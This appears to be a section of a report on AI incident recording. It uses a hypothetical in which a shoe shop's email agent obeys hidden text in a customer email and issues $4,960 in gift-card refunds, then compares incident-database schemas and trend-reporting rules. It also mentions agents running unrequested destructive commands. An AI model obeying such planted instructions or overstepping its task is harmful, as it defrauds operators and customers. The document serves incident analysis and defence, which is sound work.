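Suppose an online shoe shop uses an AI agent to answer customers' emails. The agent's job is to tell people where their parcels are, but the shop has given it an account that can also issue refunds of up to $200 without approval. On Saturday 7 March 2026, somebody sends the shop an email with instructions hidden in white text on a white background. The instructions are to refund recent orders as gift cards and send the cards to an address in the email. The agent issues 31 refunds, worth $4,960, before the shop's accountant notices on Monday.

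A trade website reports the story, a security researcher writes about it, and in June the shop publishes the results of its own investigation. The record could then look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit and linked reports | One incident, because one email caused all 31 refunds; three linked reports |
| Disclosure route | News story, based on a statement from the shop |
| Realised or potential harm | Realised: the shop lost $4,960 |
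| Who acted, and with what intent | An outsider, deliberately |
| The AI system's role | The agent acted: it issued the refunds itself |
| What failed | The agent followed instructions in a customer's email |
| Contributing factors | Refund permission the agent didn't need; no human approval; possibly no filter for hidden text |
| Evidence and confidence | Listed for each label below |
| Type of missing value | Sender's identity: unknown. Whether the model identified the text as suspicious: withheld by the supplier. Why the shop granted the permission: not yet investigated |
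| Codebook version | 2.1, applied by a human coder |
| Date of last revision | 14 June 2026: permissions added after the shop's report |

The coder marks each causal label as "known" or "potential", as in the GMF taxonomy:

| Causal label | Evidence | Confidence | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | The shop's log shows the agent issuing refunds right after it read the email | Known | Settled |
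| Misuse | The text was invisible to human readers and sent the gift cards to an outsider's address | Known | Settled |
| Excessive permissions | The shop's report lists what the agent's account could do | Known | Settled |
| No filter for hidden text | The supplier added a filter a week later | Potential | The supplier's change log from before the attack |

This record appears in searches for failures, misuse and excessive permissions. All three labels can apply because each describes a different aspect of the incident. The agent did something its operator hadn't intended, a person used it to steal, and the shop had given it a power it didn't need. With only one cause field, an engineer might have recorded just the failure, and a fraud investigator just the misuse.

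Separate fields also make similar cases easy to compare. If an honest customer had pasted an old refund notice into an email and the agent had acted on it, the record would list the same failure and the same excessive permission, but no misuse. If the agent had tried to issue the refunds but its account had lacked permission, the record would list the harm as potential instead of realised, and excessive permission would not be a contributing factor.

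Most real records would contain less information than this one. The shop in the example published its logs and its agent's permissions, but tool access is unknown in all 487 of AIR's records. Ezell and colleagues want every report on an agent to include the exact version of the system, the tools the agent had, what each tool allowed it to do, and activity logs with the sensitive parts removed. This evidence would supply much of what is missing.

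### How three existing proposals compare

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, compared the fields of the AIID and AIAAIC and found them incompatible. They proposed a combined list of 30 fields, four of which stay private because they concern the submission. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, drew up CSET's list of components for a mandatory reporting system. They used twelve AI databases and documents, as well as reporting systems from transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. Sidhu and colleagues published a third proposal, a reporting template, with their survey of open problems.

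| Field | Agarwal and Nene | Dixon and Frase | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit and linked reports | Incident number and a source link | No | Number linking successive reports |
| Disclosure route | News source only, kept private | Reporter's identity only | Reporter's role only |
| Realised or potential harm | No | Yes | No |
| Who acted, and with what intent | Developer and deployer, no intent | Partly, among the causes | "User behaviour", no intent |
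| The AI system's role | No | No | Main or other contributing system |
| What failed | In a single cause field | Yes, as technical factors | Yes |
| Contributing factors | In the same cause field | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence and confidence for each cause | No | No | No |
| Type of missing value | No | No | "Unknown" only |
| Codebook version | No | No | No |
| Date of last revision | No | No | Date of each report |

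Agarwal and Nene's cause field can hold several entries, so a coder could list both the hidden instructions and the refund permission. But no field covers intent, so an analyst could find the misuse only if the coder had described it. Their list of causes, written for telecoms and energy networks, includes "AI misconfiguration" and "security vulnerability", and the shop's case fits both.

CSET's list is better because it lets the coder record a system vulnerability as a technical factor, and abuse and a lack of safeguards as other factors. Dixon and Frase separate technical factors from other factors partly to distinguish intentional from unintentional harm. The split doesn't quite do this, because the "other" group contains both deliberate abuse and weak governance, which is rarely deliberate. CSET's earlier taxonomy for the AIID had a separate field for the probable level of intent, and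 the newer list would be better with one too.

In Sidhu and colleagues' template, the reporter first describes what the system did, without explaining why, and then ticks every suspected factor. For the shoe shop, those could include model issue, deployment context and external factors. None of these boxes shows that somebody attacked the shop on purpose, since "external factors" could also mean a power cut. The template lets reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and it would be easy to improve it by extending those marks to the causes.

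None of the three includes a codebook version, which is understandable because they are mainly lists of what to find out about an event, and the version matters only once somebody labels thousands of events over several years. Whoever runs the database can add the version and the revision date without asking reporters for more information.

The eleven fields concern causes, so a full record also needs parts of these proposals. Agarwal and Nene include the application's version, which is needed to tell whether an update fixed the problem. CSET's list covers severity and the safeguards already in place, and Sidhu and colleagues include separate dates for the start, detection and end of an incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests recording whether anyone audited the system before deployment.

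### Rules for publishing a trend

Even when the records are good, a published trend can mislead, so anyone who publishes one should first state which incidents it covers. *Whose Risks Count?*, for example, compares incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US financial regulator, so it leaves out private companies. The paper acknowledges this limitation and notes that OpenAI, then private, was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. A reader who missed the limitation could badly misjudge which companies the incidents involve.

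Mengesha and colleagues suggest writing the question in a fixed form: among a given group with a given opportunity for harm, how many harmful events happen per period? For the shoe shop's problem, the question could be: "Among customer-service agents that can issue refunds, how many issue one on an outsider's hidden instructions each year?" This wording makes it clear that someone has to find out how many such agents there are.

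The published figure should come with the coders' agreement, the share of unknowns and a frozen copy of the data. If the categories have changed, it also needs the results of an overlap sample coded under both sets of rules. An invented example might read:

"Among AI agent incidents reported by the same 40 sources in both years, the share coded as misuse rose from 22% of 310 incidents in the first year to 27% of 420 in the second. Another 18% in the first year and 21% in the second were coded as unknown for misuse. Two coders independently labelled 150 incidents from each year, and their agreement was κ = 0.71 in both years. The codebook did not change. Each year's count comes from a snapshot taken on 31 January of the following year."

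A reader can see from this that the evidence for a rise in misuse is weak. Depending on the incidents whose causes are unknown, misuse could account for 22% to 40% of incidents in the first year and 27% to 48% in the second, so its share may have fallen. Even if every cause were known, a five-point difference between groups of this size could easily be chance. A headline saying that misuse had risen by almost a quarter would be arithmetically correct but would omit this uncertainty.

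Publishers should also say in which direction they expect the remaining biases to skew the data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposite effects on the AIID. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, while incidents that have become routine get less coverage. The paper suggests that the missing routine incidents probably matter much more, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement, so the net effect could be in either direction.

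How much evidence a claim needs depends on what it says:

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email can make an agent issue refunds | One well-documented record |
| This has happened at least 20 times | Twenty such records, without duplicates |
| It makes up a growing share of recorded incidents | The same sources and coding rules in both years, good agreement and few unknowns |
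| It is becoming more frequent | An estimate of how many cases go unrecorded and, for a rate, the amount of exposure |
| Human approval prevents it | Comparable agents with and without approval, including those that had no incident |

Public records are good evidence that a mechanism exists, which can help developers find gaps in their tests. Kumar and colleagues compared AIR with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for AI agents. In every test, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, much like the email to the shoe shop. AIR includes 92 safety failures that involved no attacker, such as destructive commands that nobody requested. A developer who relied only on InjecAgent would never test for those. A single well-documented failure would be enough to reveal this gap, so the comparison doesn't require AIR to be representative.

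Frequency is much harder, especially for misuse. Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams but could classify neither trend, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and failed attempts go unreported. The researchers could classify the trend in voice-cloning fraud, but only with a weak measure of exposure that didn't count the people fraudsters had targeted.

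Companies that run agents have some of the missing numbers. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends working with them directly and using their logs of near misses. Suppose the shoe shop's supplier detects 1,000 emails with hidden instructions in one year, 4 of which succeed, and 4,000 the next year, 8 of which succeed. Successful attacks have doubled, but the success rate has halved, from 0.4% to 0.2%, because detected attempts have quadrupled. A public database would contain at most the 12 successes. The supplier's figures could also mislead, because a better detector would find more attempts.

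### Objections to a detailed record

People may not fill in long forms. By 2024, the AIID had more than 750 incidents, but Paeth and colleagues report that only 214 had labels from CSET's harm taxonomy and 188 had GMF labels. Dixon and Frase argue that simple, adaptable taxonomies get more use than sophisticated ones, and they suggest a shorter form for members of the public.

The required core could therefore consist of six questions: what the unit is, how the event became known, whether harm occurred, who acted and with what intent, what role the AI had, and what failed. "Unknown" would be a valid answer to each. Software could fill in the codebook version and the dates. Contributing factors and detailed evidence could follow in later updates, as in the EU's staged reports.

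But a short core set of fields leaves out most of the reasons an incident happened, and if coders complete the other fields only for cases that interest them, the detailed records will be unrepresentative. Completing every field for a random sample would help. If a database gains 2,000 incidents in a year and coders find excessive permissions in 60 of 200 chosen at random, they could estimate that about 24% to 37% of all the year's incidents involved excessive permissions. That range assumes the sources show whether permissions were excessive, which they often don't.

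Fear of liability is harder to deal with. Ezell and colleagues note that companies don't know what legal risk they take on by documenting an incident, which discourages full reports. Confidential reporting has worked in aviation, where the Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected more than a million reports from pilots, mechanics and others. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats the anonymity of reporters and the enforcement of reporting as separate design choices, so a regulator could require reports and still keep reporters' names out of the public record.

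Aviation has two advantages over AI in confidential reporting. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation, which gives pilots a reason to report. Pilots are also numerous enough to stay anonymous, whereas so few companies build the most powerful AI models that a description of an incident may identify the developer even without its name. Making fields in an incident record confidential also doesn't stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its own documents. Confidentiality may bring in more reports, but it doesn't make them representative. Kumar and colleagues point to a warning from NASA, which runs the aviation system, that its voluntary reports can't show how often events happen or whether they are increasing.

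Detailed records could also help attackers. The public version of the shoe shop's record can include the fact that the email contained hidden text but omit the wording that worked. AIR's curators similarly publish short excerpts and no new attack code, though they acknowledge that this reduces the risk without removing it. A proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) would let only government agencies see sensitive details about the AI systems in incident reports.

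Secrecy also causes problems. Other shops using the same agent may need the exact wording to test their own defences, and outside researchers can't check a causal label without seeing the evidence for it. A government collection of working attacks would itself be an attractive target. One compromise is to send the details to affected suppliers at once and publish them after a fixed period, unless the weakness is still open. Until then, the public record should mark those fields as withheld so that nobody mistakes them for unknowns. This compromise works poorly for models that anyone can download, because old copies may stay in use for years without a fix.

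Finally, early causal labels can become permanent if nobody checks them against later findings. Paeth and colleagues describe how experts reviewing GMF's "known" and "potential" labels can upgrade or downgrade them. A database should show these changes by keeping the old label, the new one, the date and the reason. Analysts could then count how many of a year's labels nobody had reviewed since the first week.

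Corrections happen only if someone finds new evidence and has time to enter it. Newspapers often don't follow up on a story, and Paeth and colleagues warn that some facts can't be obtained even when reporting is compulsory. Companies with lawyers will request more corrections than victims do, so the log should show who asked for each change and what evidence they provided. It would help if someone without a stake in the outcome decided whether to accept each change. AIR's curators, whose employer sells security products for AI agents, planned a correction process independent of the company, but it wasn't yet running when they froze their data in September 2026.
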